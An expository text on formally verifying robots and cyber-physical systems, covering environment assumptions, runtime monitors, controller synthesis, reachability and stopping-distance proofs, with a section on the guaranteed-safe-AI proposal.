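A site manager who wanted to monitor these assumptions would need a list of them, but the 2025 survey by Li and colleagues suggests that published proofs rarely provide one. The survey covers cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and draws on 43 papers on verification, 36 on control and 25 on assurance during operation. Li and colleagues searched each paper for "assume" and for phrases such as "given" and "provided that". They recorded each assumption with the guarantee it supported and anything the paper stated about what happens if the assumption fails. They then developed 14 labels from this material and sorted them into four categories.

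The four categories are modelling, sensing and perception, external constraints (19% of the labels), and physical assumptions (18.7%). External constraints include people's behavior, possible faults and ready-made tools such as simulators. The most common label, at 35.5%, is for properties of the chosen mathematical model. The label for the environment and other agents accounts for only 7.1%.

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the support for safety than for feasibility or performance. Li and colleagues conclude that papers often leave the connection between reliable perception and safety implicit. They cite one paper as a good example because it states an exact limit, with at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements missing. An engineer could check this limit by counting missing measurements.

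Li and colleagues also found that many safety guarantees hold only from certain starting conditions. This suggests a seventh assumption for the hall, that the agent's initial beliefs are true. The model checker starts from the agent's initial state, in which the agent might believe that it is at its dock. If a technician restarts the robot halfway down an aisle, that belief is false from the first step.

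The survey left out statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", because no observation could show them to be false. It also has no label for the assumption that the requirement is still the right one, because it defines an assumption as a condition for a guarantee to hold in the real world. During the fire alarm, the guarantee that the robot stops for obstacles still holds, even though nobody wants the robot to stop for them then.

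These figures describe what authors write, which may differ from what engineers know. Li and colleagues acknowledge that page limits may explain some omissions and that they may have counted some assumptions about sensing under their broad label for mathematical models. They also excluded research on interaction with people, so the survey can't show how often engineers state assumptions about human behavior. They advise authors to state what the sensors must deliver and to report how the guarantee changes when the sensors deliver less. In the hall robot's case, the electrician could then check the sensor requirements before changing the lamps.

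### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

A dispute about much more capable AI systems also centres on the gap between the world and the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues propose requiring developers of dangerous systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee would consist of a world model, a safety specification stated in terms of that model, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. They argue that tests alone cannot provide such a guarantee, because test results apply only to conditions like those tested, and powerful AI will itself create new conditions.

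Their proposal for modelling people resembles an unrestricted environment model. The world model would contain a set of possible behaviors rather than a prediction of what a person will do, and the proof would have to cover every behavior in the set. They think level 5 might be achievable for a system's sensors but not for social phenomena.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark gives an example of what is already possible. A program extracted the algorithm that a neural network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as ordinary code. Tegmark and his collaborators then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. He calls this a toy example, but uses it to argue that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as selling drugs without them already is. However, addition is an unusually favourable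 case because its inputs and its requirement are both mathematical, so the proof needs no assumptions about how the program relates to the physical world.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks that many papers substantially over-claim. One of the easier goals, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, is a machine that makes DNA to order but provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a list of sequences, a program can check each order by comparing its string of letters with those on the list. But a newly designed pathogen would not be on the list. To prove that the machine never makes anything harmful, engineers would need a model of what a sequence does inside a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine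 whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

A buyer also has to know that the machine matches the one described in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect, or someone may have altered it after it was built. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose hardware that is guaranteed to reveal tampering. This would reduce the number of parts that need inspection, but someone would still have to check that the tamper-revealing parts match their design.

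Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately, and give three replies. One is that the guarantee can include the uncertainty of the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably satisfies its requirement in the model for *n* steps, then it satisfies the requirement in the real world with probability at least

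$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The formula is useful for short tasks. Suppose the hall robot makes one decision per second for eight hours, or 28,800 decisions, and ε is one in a million. The guarantee is about 97% for one night and about 0.003% for a year of nightly runs. The robot may still do well all year, since an error in the model need not cause an accident, but the proof gives almost no reason to expect that. ε is also an assumption about the environment. If engineers estimated it under the old lamps, the 97% may be wrong on the first night under the new ones.

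Their second reply is that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model. The inference is weak because someone with a plan can watch what happens, correct mistakes along the way, and succeed by a single route, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route in advance.

The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This reply is stronger, and it is also the best argument for the unrestricted proofs about the hall robot. It is a good reason to write the model down, but the model may still be inaccurate.

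No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will behave safely, but engineers only need to verify the program they build. They can design it to be verifiable, as the satellite team did when it gave its agent an explicit list of beliefs and plans. Some writers were still arguing in 2025 that the mathematical result makes safety proofs impossible, which goes too far.

The more serious disagreement is about the world model. Automated provers have improved considerably since 2024, but researchers can't use them to measure the grip of a wet floor or find out what people want from a robot. One application Dalrymple and colleagues sketch is a household robot that must ensure "no harm comes to humans". Their short description of its world model lists the layouts of homes, the tasks to be done and the constraints on the robot, but doesn't mention the people who live there.

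## What is gained and risked by restricting the environment model?

An unrestricted environment model allows every sequence of percepts, which makes checks large and in most cases makes it impossible to prove that the robot will achieve anything. A restricted model assumes that some of these sequences never occur. Engineers can then finish checks that were too large and prove requirements that were false in the unrestricted model, but the certificate depends on people, floors and equipment behaving as assumed.

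### A driver who never makes mistakes

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, measured the gain on a cruise control for a car on a simulated motorway. Its agent can receive four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. An unrestricted model can supply any of the 16 combinations. The restricted model makes two assumptions about the driver:

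- The driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time.
- The driver accelerates only when it is safe.

Ten of the 16 combinations are compatible with both. The requirement, with **B** for "the car believes", was

$$\Box\,\big(\mathbf{B}\,\textit{safe} \rightarrow \Box\Diamond\,(\mathbf{B}\,\textit{safe} \vee \mathbf{B}\,\textit{braking})\big)$$

Once the car has believed that it is safe to accelerate, then at every later point it must eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. The initial condition is needed because the program brakes only when the percept "safe" disappears, so a car that never had this percept might never brake.

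| Environment model | States | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 4,906 | 32:17 |
| Restricted | 1,677 | 8:22 |

The restricted check needed about a third of the states and a quarter of the time. This program satisfied the requirement in both models, so its certificate does not depend on the two assumptions and still holds if a driver presses both pedals at once.

The original agent accelerates for the driver only when it is safe, and brakes when it isn't, even if the driver is still pressing the accelerator. Many people think a car should not override its driver, so Ferrando and colleagues then wrote a version without these two restrictions. It fails verification in the unrestricted model, because a driver who keeps accelerating when it is unsafe stops the car from ever braking. It passes in the restricted model, which excludes such drivers. In the simulator, they could make the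 verified car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe.

### A monitor made from the same assumptions

Ferrando and colleagues had expected this problem. They write the assumptions as a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. Their tools turn this expression into both the environment for the model checker and a runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether the assumptions still hold. The monitor receives every action of the agent and every appearance or disappearance of a percept. If the trace expression permits the event, the monitor updates its state. Otherwise it reports an error, as it did in the simulation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration.

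The monitor and the environment model used in the proof come from the same description, so the engineers can't accidentally monitor a different assumption from the one they used in the proof, provided that the translation is correct. Ferrando and colleagues had not yet proved the translation correct.

The trace expression excludes careless driving, but it also makes an assumption about the traffic. It forbids the percept "driver accelerates" while "safe" is absent, and it also forbids "safe" from disappearing while the driver is accelerating. Ordinary traffic will break this assumption. If a lorry ahead brakes hard, even an excellent driver needs a moment to lift their foot, and the assumption is false during that moment.

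An alarm means the car has left the situations the proof covers. The car may still be safe, and Ferrando and colleagues leave to later work which violations are dangerous. During testing, developers can correct the assumption and run the model checker again. In service, a human or a failsafe system has to take over, which is a separate problem.

*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), by the same group, adds a more readable language for assumptions and repeats the cruise-control check. It keeps the assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, but replaces the one about the two pedals. The new assumption is that the car never perceives that it is at the speed limit before it has perceived the driver accelerating. The number of states fell from 7,378 to 2,947, and the time from 12:07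 to 4:33 minutes. However, the program's plan is to accelerate to the speed limit without the driver's help. The new assumption excludes the run in which this plan works as intended, so the restricted check does not cover what the car does after it reaches the limit that way.

The 2021 paper also describes a case where verification finished only with the restricted model. In a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, an agent patrols four points and operates a mast and an arm. The check ran out of memory on the unrestricted model, but with nine assumptions it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. Some of these assumptions are hard to doubt, such as that the mast is never both open and closed. Another rules out a jammed mast by assuming that an order to open it always results in the percept "mast open". The engineers could not compare the two models to see whether the proof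 needed its assumptions, as they could for the cruise control, so they have to treat every assumption as necessary. The monitor can at least check them quickly, since it took about half a millisecond per event in the cruise-control tests.

### Premises and conclusion

These proofs follow a pattern called assume-guarantee reasoning, which splits the argument about a robot and its site into two parts that different people can check. Let *A* be an environmental assumption, *E_A* the most permissive environment model in which *A* holds, and *S* the actual site. For a requirement φ on all runs, the rule is

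$$\frac{R \parallel E_A \models \varphi \qquad\quad S \models A}{R \parallel S \models \varphi}$$

The premises are above the line and the conclusion is below it. The left premise is that the robot satisfies φ in every environment that keeps to *A*, which a model checker can establish. The right premise is that everything that happens at the site keeps to *A*. If both are true, *E_A* contains every sequence of events at the site, so the conclusion follows. Only the left premise held for the altered cruise control.

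Sometimes engineers can prove the premise about the site too. Suppose the storage hall has an automatic door, and the robot's proof assumes that it opens within five seconds of a request. The door is run by software, so a model checker can verify that its controller sends the order to open in time. Nobody can prove that people won't leave pallets in front of the dock. That premise rests on instructions, habit and occasional inspection, all of which can change with a new shift pattern.

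Proofs that depend on assumptions about another robot need care when two robots rely on each other. Suppose two robots share a hall, and engineers prove that each stays in its lane at the next step if the other has stayed in its lane so far. If both start in their lanes, neither can be the first to leave, so both stay in them forever. But suppose instead that each robot gives way to the other, and the engineers prove that each eventually moves if the other eventually moves. Both proofs are still correct if the robots wait for each other forever, so they don't show that either robot will move. Circular arguments can work for safety properties because any violation must first occur at some particular step, but there is no such step when a liveness property fails.

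A monitor also cannot check liveness assumptions, because it can never observe an endless run to its end. Engineers therefore have to replace an assumption like "the dock is always eventually free" with one that sets a deadline, like "nobody ever blocks the dock for more than an hour".

### Assumptions found from counterexamples

To use the rule, engineers need to find a suitable *A*. In *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet write the whole environment as a list of temporal-logic formulas and use the model checker NuXmv to test whether the list implies the requirement.

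Dinh and Holvoet also include in the verified system the code that turns measurements into percepts, such as the code that reports a low battery below some threshold. Their assumptions can therefore be about distances and battery levels, whereas Dennis and colleagues state assumptions about percepts. For the hall robot, engineers could assume that the route to the dock is never longer than 150 metres, and staff who want to move the racks could check their plans against that limit.

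Allowing distances to be any real number makes the check harder because the model then has infinitely many states. NuXmv searches only for counterexamples up to some length, so it can miss longer ones. Restricting distances to whole numbers in a fixed range makes the check complete, but the model is then less faithful to the real environment.

Dinh and Holvoet's example is a drone that inspects three points around pylons. It may land only at its landing place and fly only after receiving permission, and it must eventually visit all three points. They derived the assumptions partly from their knowledge of the drone and partly from the counterexamples that NuXmv returned, some of which showed failures they had not thought of. To verify that the drone eventually visits all three points, they had to assume, among other things, that the operator eventually starts the mission and never aborts it.

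This is a good way to discover what a proof needs. But engineers who find a counterexample can be tempted to assume that the world will never behave that way, because this is usually less work than improving the robot. In the drone example, one assumption is that the altitude falls to zero only when the drone carries out its landing action. A drone with a dead battery comes down wherever it is, but the model contains no such run. The theorem that the drone lands only at its landing place therefore covers only deliberate landings, and does not rule out a drone with a dead battery falling on someone under the pylons.

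### Proofs about nothing

If the assumptions contradict one another, no run satisfies all of them. An implication with a false condition is true, so the model checker will vacuously verify any requirement, including both "the robot eventually docks" and "the robot never docks".

Dinh and Holvoet's paper may contain an example. They want to assume that eventually nothing blocks the drone, and they print a formula that, with shorter names, is

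$$\Diamond\Box\,\big(\textit{flying\_to\_point} \wedge \textit{index} < 3 \wedge \textit{next\_distance} < \textit{distance}\big)$$

The index is the number of points the drone has visited. It starts at 0, never decreases, and is required to eventually reach 3. Under the formula, however, the index stays below 3 forever from some moment on, which contradicts this requirement. The formula also makes the distance to the next point shrink at every step forever, which is impossible for whole numbers in a fixed range. No run of the whole-number model satisfies this assumption, so the proof would succeed even for a drone that never took off. The formula probably contains a misprint. If the second "∧" were an arrow, the drone would only have to get closer whenever it is flying to a point it has not yet visited, which is a sensible assumption.

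A simple test finds contradictions of this kind. The engineers keep the assumptions and replace the requirement with a statement that is always false. If the model checker still reports success, no run satisfies the assumptions. The engineers can learn more by having the model checker prove that the assumptions can never all hold. If the assumptions are consistent, the proof fails and the model checker produces a counterexample, which is a run that satisfies all of them. Somebody who knows the hall can then judge whether that run looks like an ordinary night.

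A requirement can also be vacuous by itself. The hall robot must not drive forward while it has the percept "obstacle ahead", but the formula for this requirement holds trivially in a model where the percept never appears. Engineers can detect this by checking whether □¬*obstacle_ahead* also holds. If it does, the proof doesn't cover the robot's reaction to an obstacle. More generally, automatic tools replace parts of a requirement with "true" or "false" and report the parts that don't affect the result.

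Assumptions that contradict each other only in some situations can pass the general tests. Suppose the engineers assume that the dock is free whenever the battery is low, and also that a cleaning machine occupies the dock from two to three every night. Together, these imply that the battery is never low between two and three. The model checker therefore ignores any night when the battery is low during that hour, but the general tests still pass because plenty of other nights satisfy the assumptions. To find the contradiction, the engineers would have to check specifically for a run in which the battery is low at half past two.

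### Controllers built from assumptions

Instead of writing a program and checking it, engineers can write down only the assumptions and guarantees and let an algorithm construct the controller. This is called synthesis. For arbitrary formulas of linear temporal logic, its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Robot engineers therefore often use a more limited form called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", for which the time grows only polynomially with the number of states. Leaving out the starting conditions, a GR(1) specification has the form

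$$\Big(\Box\,\rho_e \wedge \bigwedge_i \Box\Diamond\,a_i\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\Box\,\rho_r \wedge \bigwedge_j \Box\Diamond\,g_j\Big)$$

Here ρₑ restricts what the environment can do in one step, and each *aᵢ* is a condition that the environment makes true repeatedly, such as "the doorway is clear". ρᵣ restricts the robot's steps, for example by forbidding it to drive at an obstacle, and each *gⱼ* is a goal that the robot must reach repeatedly, such as "aisle 3 inspected".

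The algorithm treats the specification as a game. In each round, the environment chooses the percepts and then the robot chooses an action. The robot wins if it keeps reaching all its goals, or if the environment stops fulfilling one of its conditions. The algorithm discards states from which the robot cannot force a win, and repeats this until there are none left to discard. If the starting state remains, the algorithm builds a controller from the winning moves. Otherwise, it reports that no controller exists.

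A controller made in this way satisfies the specification by construction, but the specification is an implication. Suppose ρₑ includes the assumption that nobody enters an aisle while the robot is moving in it. If somebody does, that assumption is false for the rest of the run, so the implication is true whatever the robot does next, and the specification no longer requires the robot to stop for obstacles. The algorithm did not have to find a good reaction, so the controller may have no entry for this input, or an arbitrary one. A programmer who made the same assumption would probably have written a general rule to stop for obstacles, and that rule would still work.

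The robot can also satisfy its specification by making the assumption false. If the specification assumes that the environment will repeatedly clear the doorway, the robot can park there to make this impossible, and so satisfy the specification without inspecting any aisles. Engineers can prevent this by assuming only what the environment can fulfil whatever the robot does, for example that no person or pallet blocks the doorway forever.

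The most important repair is to move the safety rules out of the implication:

$$\Box\,\rho_r \wedge \big(\text{assumptions} \rightarrow \text{goals}\big)$$

Now the robot must follow its own rules in any environment, and a broken assumption releases it only from its goals. The algorithm will find a controller only if the robot can follow these rules without help from the environment. The robot can always obey a rule against driving forward while "obstacle ahead" is present, because it can stay still. But the algorithm would find no controller for a rule that the robot must never run out of power away from its dock, since the dock might be blocked and the robot can't make anyone clear it.

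### How much deviation can a robot tolerate?

When an assumption fails, the certificate no longer applies, but the requirement may still hold. Kang argues in *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems* that environments change over time and that engineers should deal with possible deviations explicitly throughout development. One way is to compute in advance which deviations a system can tolerate.

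*A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) defines a system's robustness as the largest set of unexpected environment behaviors under which it still satisfies its requirement. The paper's tool computes all the environment behaviors the system can tolerate and removes the expected ones. Infinitely many may remain, so the tool groups them by the last expected state and the first unexpected action, and prints the shortest example from each group.

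Zhang and colleagues calculated which deviations from the expected environment two network protocols can tolerate while still meeting the requirement that messages go in and come out alternately. The alternating-bit protocol, which resends messages until it receives a matching reply, tolerates 107 groups of deviations, including lost and duplicated messages. A naive protocol designed for a perfect channel tolerates four, although the researchers had expected none. All four involve a corrupted label on the message, which the requirement did not mention, so the calculation exposed a gap in the requirement.

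*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) describes a deviation as a set of extra moves that the environment might make. Its small abstract example also fits the hall robot's charging dock. The dock is ready, cooling or off. The robot takes a charge whenever one is available, but to protect its battery it must never take more than two in a night. A healthy dock starts the night ready, gives one charge, then moves to cooling and gives no more. Nothing else switches it off during the night.

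A faulty dock might give extra charges, each taking it from one state to another or back to the same one. There are nine possible moves of this kind. One is the normal charge, which leaves eight extra moves and 2⁸ = 256 possible deviations, counting the one with no extra moves. Three of the moves are never tolerable: ready to ready, cooling to cooling, and cooling to ready. Each creates a loop in which the robot charges forever. The robot can tolerate each of the other five alone, but not in every combination. These are the largest sets it can tolerate:

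| Extra charges the dock may give | Longest series of charges |
|---|---|
| Ready → off, cooling → off | Two: ready → cooling → off |
| Ready → off, off → cooling | Two: ready → off → cooling |
| Off → ready, off → cooling, off → off | One, because the dock is never off |

A deviation is tolerable if and only if one of these three sets contains it, and 12 of the 256 deviations meet this condition. The moves "cooling → off" and "off → cooling" are each harmless alone, so a technician who tested one fault at a time would have accepted both. Together they let the dock alternate between the two states and charge the battery all night.

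The method's most serious case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw led to the deaths of several patients. The requirement is that a part called the flattener is in place whenever the machine fires X-rays. In the restricted model, a nurse selects a beam, presses "enter", waits for the machine to be ready and fires. Both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, satisfy the requirement in this model, so a standard proof using it would have certified the fatal design. But Meira-Góes and colleagues computed that only the Therac-20 tolerates a nurse who selects the electron beam, goes back and changes to X-rays, because it has a hardware lock that prevents firing until the flattener has turned into place. The Therac-25 lacks the lock and could fire too early. When they changed the model of its software to block the keys until the flattener had moved, it became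 as robust as the older machine.

The tool took less than five seconds on each case, but the environments had at most eleven states, and the worst-case time grows exponentially. None of the cases is a mobile robot, and one, a fare system for public transport, tolerated no deviations. The method covers only safety properties, and the extra moves can use only states and actions already in the model. It can therefore represent a dock that charges the robot at the wrong time, but not people shoving the robot aside.

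Many changes at a site can be described by a number, such as the grip of the floor. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) defines tolerance to such changes as the largest range of parameter values for which a controller still satisfies its requirement. The paper deals with controllers that have learned by trial and error, but the definition also fits a simple braking rule. The hall robot that starts to brake 0.4 metres from a person at 1 metre per second needs a deceleration of at least 1²/(2 × 0.4) = 1.25 metres per second squared, ignoring reaction time. Its proof assumed 2, so the robot can still stop in time on a floor somewhat more slippery than assumed, but not on the wet floor, which allows only 1.

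## How far do worst-case bounds on motion protect a robot?

A proof about movement has to assume bounds on several quantities, including the floor's grip, the speed of people, the robot's reaction time and the error of its sensors. A bound such as "nobody in the hall moves faster than 1.5 metres per second" still allows people to turn, stop or walk straight at the robot at any time. The proof has to cover the worst that anyone can do within the bounds, but it does not apply if a bound is exceeded.

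### A game against the worst opponent

The basic tool is the reachable set, which contains every state that a system can be in at a given time. If a robot detects a person who can't exceed 1.5 metres per second, that person will be within 1.5 metres of their detected position after one second and within 3 metres after two. A robot that stays out of this growing circle cannot hit the person, and it doesn't need to predict where they are heading.

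The calculation is harder when the robot can react to what the person does. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats this as a game between the robot and a disturbance, which stands for everything that affects the motion but is outside the robot's control, such as a person's steps or a gust of wind. Bansal, Chen, Herbert and Tomlin survey the method in the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017).

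Let *x* be the state, for example the robot's speed and its distance from a person. It changes at the rate *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*), where *u* is the robot's input and *d* the disturbance, each within its bounds. Let ℓ(*x*) be the distance to a collision, which is negative if the two overlap. The unknown is *W*(*x*, *t*), the smallest distance that will occur between time *t* and a final time *T* if the robot plays as well as it can and the disturbance does its worst. It satisfies

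$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial W}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,\nabla W \cdot f(x,u,d),\;\; \ell(x) - W(x,t)\Big\} = 0, \qquad W(x,T) = \ell(x)$$

- ∂*W*/∂*t* is the change in *W* that comes from time passing while the state stays the same.
- ∇*W* · *f* is the change that comes from the state moving. The gradient ∇*W* gives the direction in which *W* grows fastest, and *f* gives the actual motion.
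- The robot picks *u* to make this change as large as possible, and the disturbance picks *d* to make it as small as possible. Because the minimum is inside the maximum, the disturbance may choose after seeing the robot's input.
- ℓ − *W* can't be negative, because the smallest distance from now on is at most the distance now.
- The outer minimum is zero when at least one of its two parts is zero and neither is negative. So either the closest approach is happening now, or it lies ahead and *W* stays constant while both sides play their best.
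- The condition at *T* gives a computer its starting point, from which it works backwards in time.

Where *W* is positive, the robot can avoid a collision whatever the disturbance does. The robot must never enter the region where *W* is negative, because the disturbance can force a collision there. The solution also gives the robot's best input, the *u* that achieves the maximum.

Programs usually solve the equation on a grid. With 100 grid points for each variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion, so this method has its own form of state explosion.

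In the hall robot's game, someone who keeps walking towards the robot will eventually reach it, even if it stopped long ago. Unless the robot can outrun people and has room to do so, *W* is negative everywhere when *T* is late enough, and no controller can prevent the collision. Engineers therefore have to ask for something weaker than "no collision ever".

### The stopping-distance condition

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a weaker requirement called passive safety, which states that a moving robot never touches an obstacle. Any collision must therefore be caused by an obstacle running into a stationary robot.

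In their model, the robot may always brake. It may also choose a new curve and accelerate, but only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{V v}{b} + \Big(\frac{A}{b}+1\Big)\Big(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\,(v+V)\Big)$$

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *V* the greatest speed of any obstacle, *A* the robot's greatest acceleration, *b* its braking deceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the robot's braking distance. The second is how far an obstacle can move towards the robot during the *v*/*b* seconds it takes to brake. The third term accounts for the delay ε, during which the two approach each other and the robot may still be speeding up. It includes the factor *A*/*b* + 1 because the robot must then brake off the speed it gained, while the obstacle keeps moving.

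The proof shows that while the robot moves, its distance from every obstacle exceeds the sum of the first two terms. This holds at the start because the robot is standing still. Braking preserves it because the required distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap. Accelerating preserves it too, because the third term equals the extra distance that one delay can use up. If no new curve passes the test, the robot brakes on the old one, which it has already found safe. Mitsch and colleagues checked the argument with the theorem prover KeYmaera. They left all five quantities as variables, so the result holds for any values.

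The hall robot and a person now both move at 1.5 metres per second, with an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a delay of 0.1 seconds. The table gives the distances in metres for a dry floor, where the brakes achieve 2 metres per second squared, and for a wet floor, where they achieve half that.

| Part of the condition | Dry floor, *b* = 2 | Wet floor, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's braking distance | 0.5625 | 1.125 |
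| Person's approach during braking | 1.125 | 2.25 |
| Allowance for the delay | 0.4575 | 0.61 |
| Total | 2.145 | 3.985 |

The robot needs about 2.1 metres on the dry floor and about 4.0 on the wet one. Suppose the roof has leaked but the software still uses *b* = 2, and the robot starts to accelerate when a person walking towards it is just over 2.1 metres away. It speeds up for a tenth of a second and then brakes as hard as the floor allows. Two thirds of a second later, it hits the person at about 0.9 metres per second.

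The theorem is still true, but its assumption about the brakes is now false. If the person stands still, the robot needs only 1.4 metres on the wet floor, so it still stops in time with the old setting. It would also stop in time for someone approaching at up to 0.4 metres per second.

Once the engineers know the new value, they can repair the certificate without another proof, because the theorem already covers *b* = 1. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a version for brakes that lose some of their force unpredictably, as when a robot accelerates on good ground and then has to brake on a slippery patch. If the brakes may lose up to half their force, this version also requires 4.0 metres.

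The theorem prover checked the formula but not the examples printed with it, which are less reliable. A table in the paper lists minimum distances for moving obstacles, but its five values are the same as those for stationary obstacles. When the robot and the obstacle both move at 1 metre per second, with braking and acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the table gives 0.61 metres, but the formula gives 1.70. An engineer who copied a distance from the table would build an unsafe robot.

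### What passive safety leaves out

A passively safe robot may stop anywhere, including right in front of a pallet truck that cannot stop in time. Mitsch and colleagues point out this weakness and prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to brake. The extra distance is *V*²/(2*b*ₒ) + τ*V*, where *b*ₒ is the least deceleration that others can manage and τ is their longest reaction time. For a truck travelling at 1.5 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared and whose driver takes a second to react, this adds 2.6 metres and brings the total on the dry floor to about 4.8 metres. The theorem guarantees only that the driver can avoid the collision, so a driver who is looking at a phone may still hit the robot.

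Both properties also assume that the robot knows where the obstacles are. Another version of the theorem allows for error in the robot's estimate of its own position by adding the maximum error to the required distance. Adding distance does not protect a person the camera fails to detect.

Passive safety doesn't require the robot to get anywhere, so a robot that never moves satisfies it. To prove that the robot can cross an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues have to assume that the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed, since it could otherwise block the intersection forever. The safety proof relies on a maximum speed for others and the progress proof on a minimum, so a new shift pattern that changes how others move can invalidate one proof but not the other.

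### A drone among moving obstacles

Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2026), in *SANDO*, use growing reachable sets to plan the flight of a drone through places it has no map of. They consider Hamilton-Jacobi reachability rigorous but potentially too expensive in cluttered three-dimensional spaces, so their planner, developed mainly at MIT, uses simple boxes. It divides each planned flight into a few short pieces, usually five. For each piece it enlarges the box around every moving obstacle, so that in any one direction the box extends from the obstacle's estimated centre by

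$$h + v_{\max}\,(n+1)\,\Delta t + \epsilon + r$$

Here *h* is half the obstacle's estimated width, *v*ₘₐₓ its assumed greatest speed, *n* the number of the piece counted from zero, Δ*t* the duration of one piece, ϵ an allowance for estimation errors and *r* half the width of the drone. The real flights used an obstacle 0.3 metres wide, a speed bound of 0.6 metres per second, an allowance of 0.3 metres and a drone 0.9 metres wide. With these values, if each piece lasted half a second, the box would extend 1.2 metres for the first piece and 2.4 metres for the fifth. The planner then looks for a path in which each piece stays outside the boxes for that piece. It also treats unseen space as occupied and enlarges its edges in the same way, because something could fly out of it.

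The theorem guarantees that the planned flight is free of collisions if no obstacle exceeds the speed bound, the estimated positions are accurate to within ϵ, the estimated sizes are not too small, the drone follows its plan exactly, and every moving obstacle that the drone isn't tracking is in unseen space. The guarantee lasts only until the plan ends. If the drone finds no new plan in time, it hovers, and an obstacle may then fly into it. Kondo and colleagues mention a method that guarantees safety forever by letting a drone flee, but the drone must be faster than all obstacles and the space must be open.

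In simulation, the drone crossed a 100-metre forest with 50, 100 or 200 obstacles, about two thirds of them moving. When it received the obstacles' true current positions, it succeeded in all ten runs at each density, while the best of three rival planners succeeded in eight out of ten at the highest density. Kondo and colleagues had calculated the obstacles' peak speeds and set the bounds at least that high, so the simulation satisfied the speed assumption. When the drone relied on its own simulated camera, the best success rates fell to 80%, 60% and 40%, because it often detected obstacles too late, even though they moved no faster than before.

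Kondo and colleagues also flew a real drone twelve times among moving obstacles, without a collision. Four flights had a single obstacle, which in one case was a person walking at random, and eight had five foam obstacles on wheels. The team reports that the guarantee did not strictly hold, because the drone strayed from its planned path and the average position error, in the flights where they could measure it, was between 0.29 and 0.43 metres, against an allowance of 0.3. In one flight, the tracker reported an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the closest approach, and 78% of the attempts to find a new plan over the next two and a half seconds failed. Before that, the obstacle was on the drone's map but not yet recognised as moving, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

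Twelve flights are too few to show that such violations are harmless. Even if the chance of a collision were one in five per flight, all twelve flights would avoid one about 7% of the time. The protection was weakest in its assumptions about sensing and control, which failed. The wheeled obstacles stayed within their speed bound, moving at about 0.5 metres per second when the bound was 0.6.

### Bounds that traffic can live with

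Cars can't afford the worst case that physics allows, since an oncoming car could swerve across the line at any moment and no speed would be safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the company Mobileye. For a car following another in the same lane, the rules require a distance of at least

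$$v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

The rear car has speed *v*ᵣ and reaction time ρ. It accelerates at no more than *a* during that time, then brakes at no less than *b*ₘᵢₙ. The front car has speed *v*_f and brakes at no more than *b*ₘₐₓ. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, much as for the hall robot. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while braking. If both drive at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1, *a* = 2, *b*ₘᵢₙ = 4 and *b*ₘₐₓ = 8, the rear car has to keep 56.5 metres away. If the front car could stop instantly, for example by hitting a lorry, the distance would be 81.5 metres, but the rule assumes that this does not happen.

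*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a later version of the prover that Mitsch and colleagues used. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the RSS rules would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed them. The same paper calls the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. RSS bounds therefore partly define who is to blame for a crash, and a car that keeps to them can still be in a crash that another driver causes.

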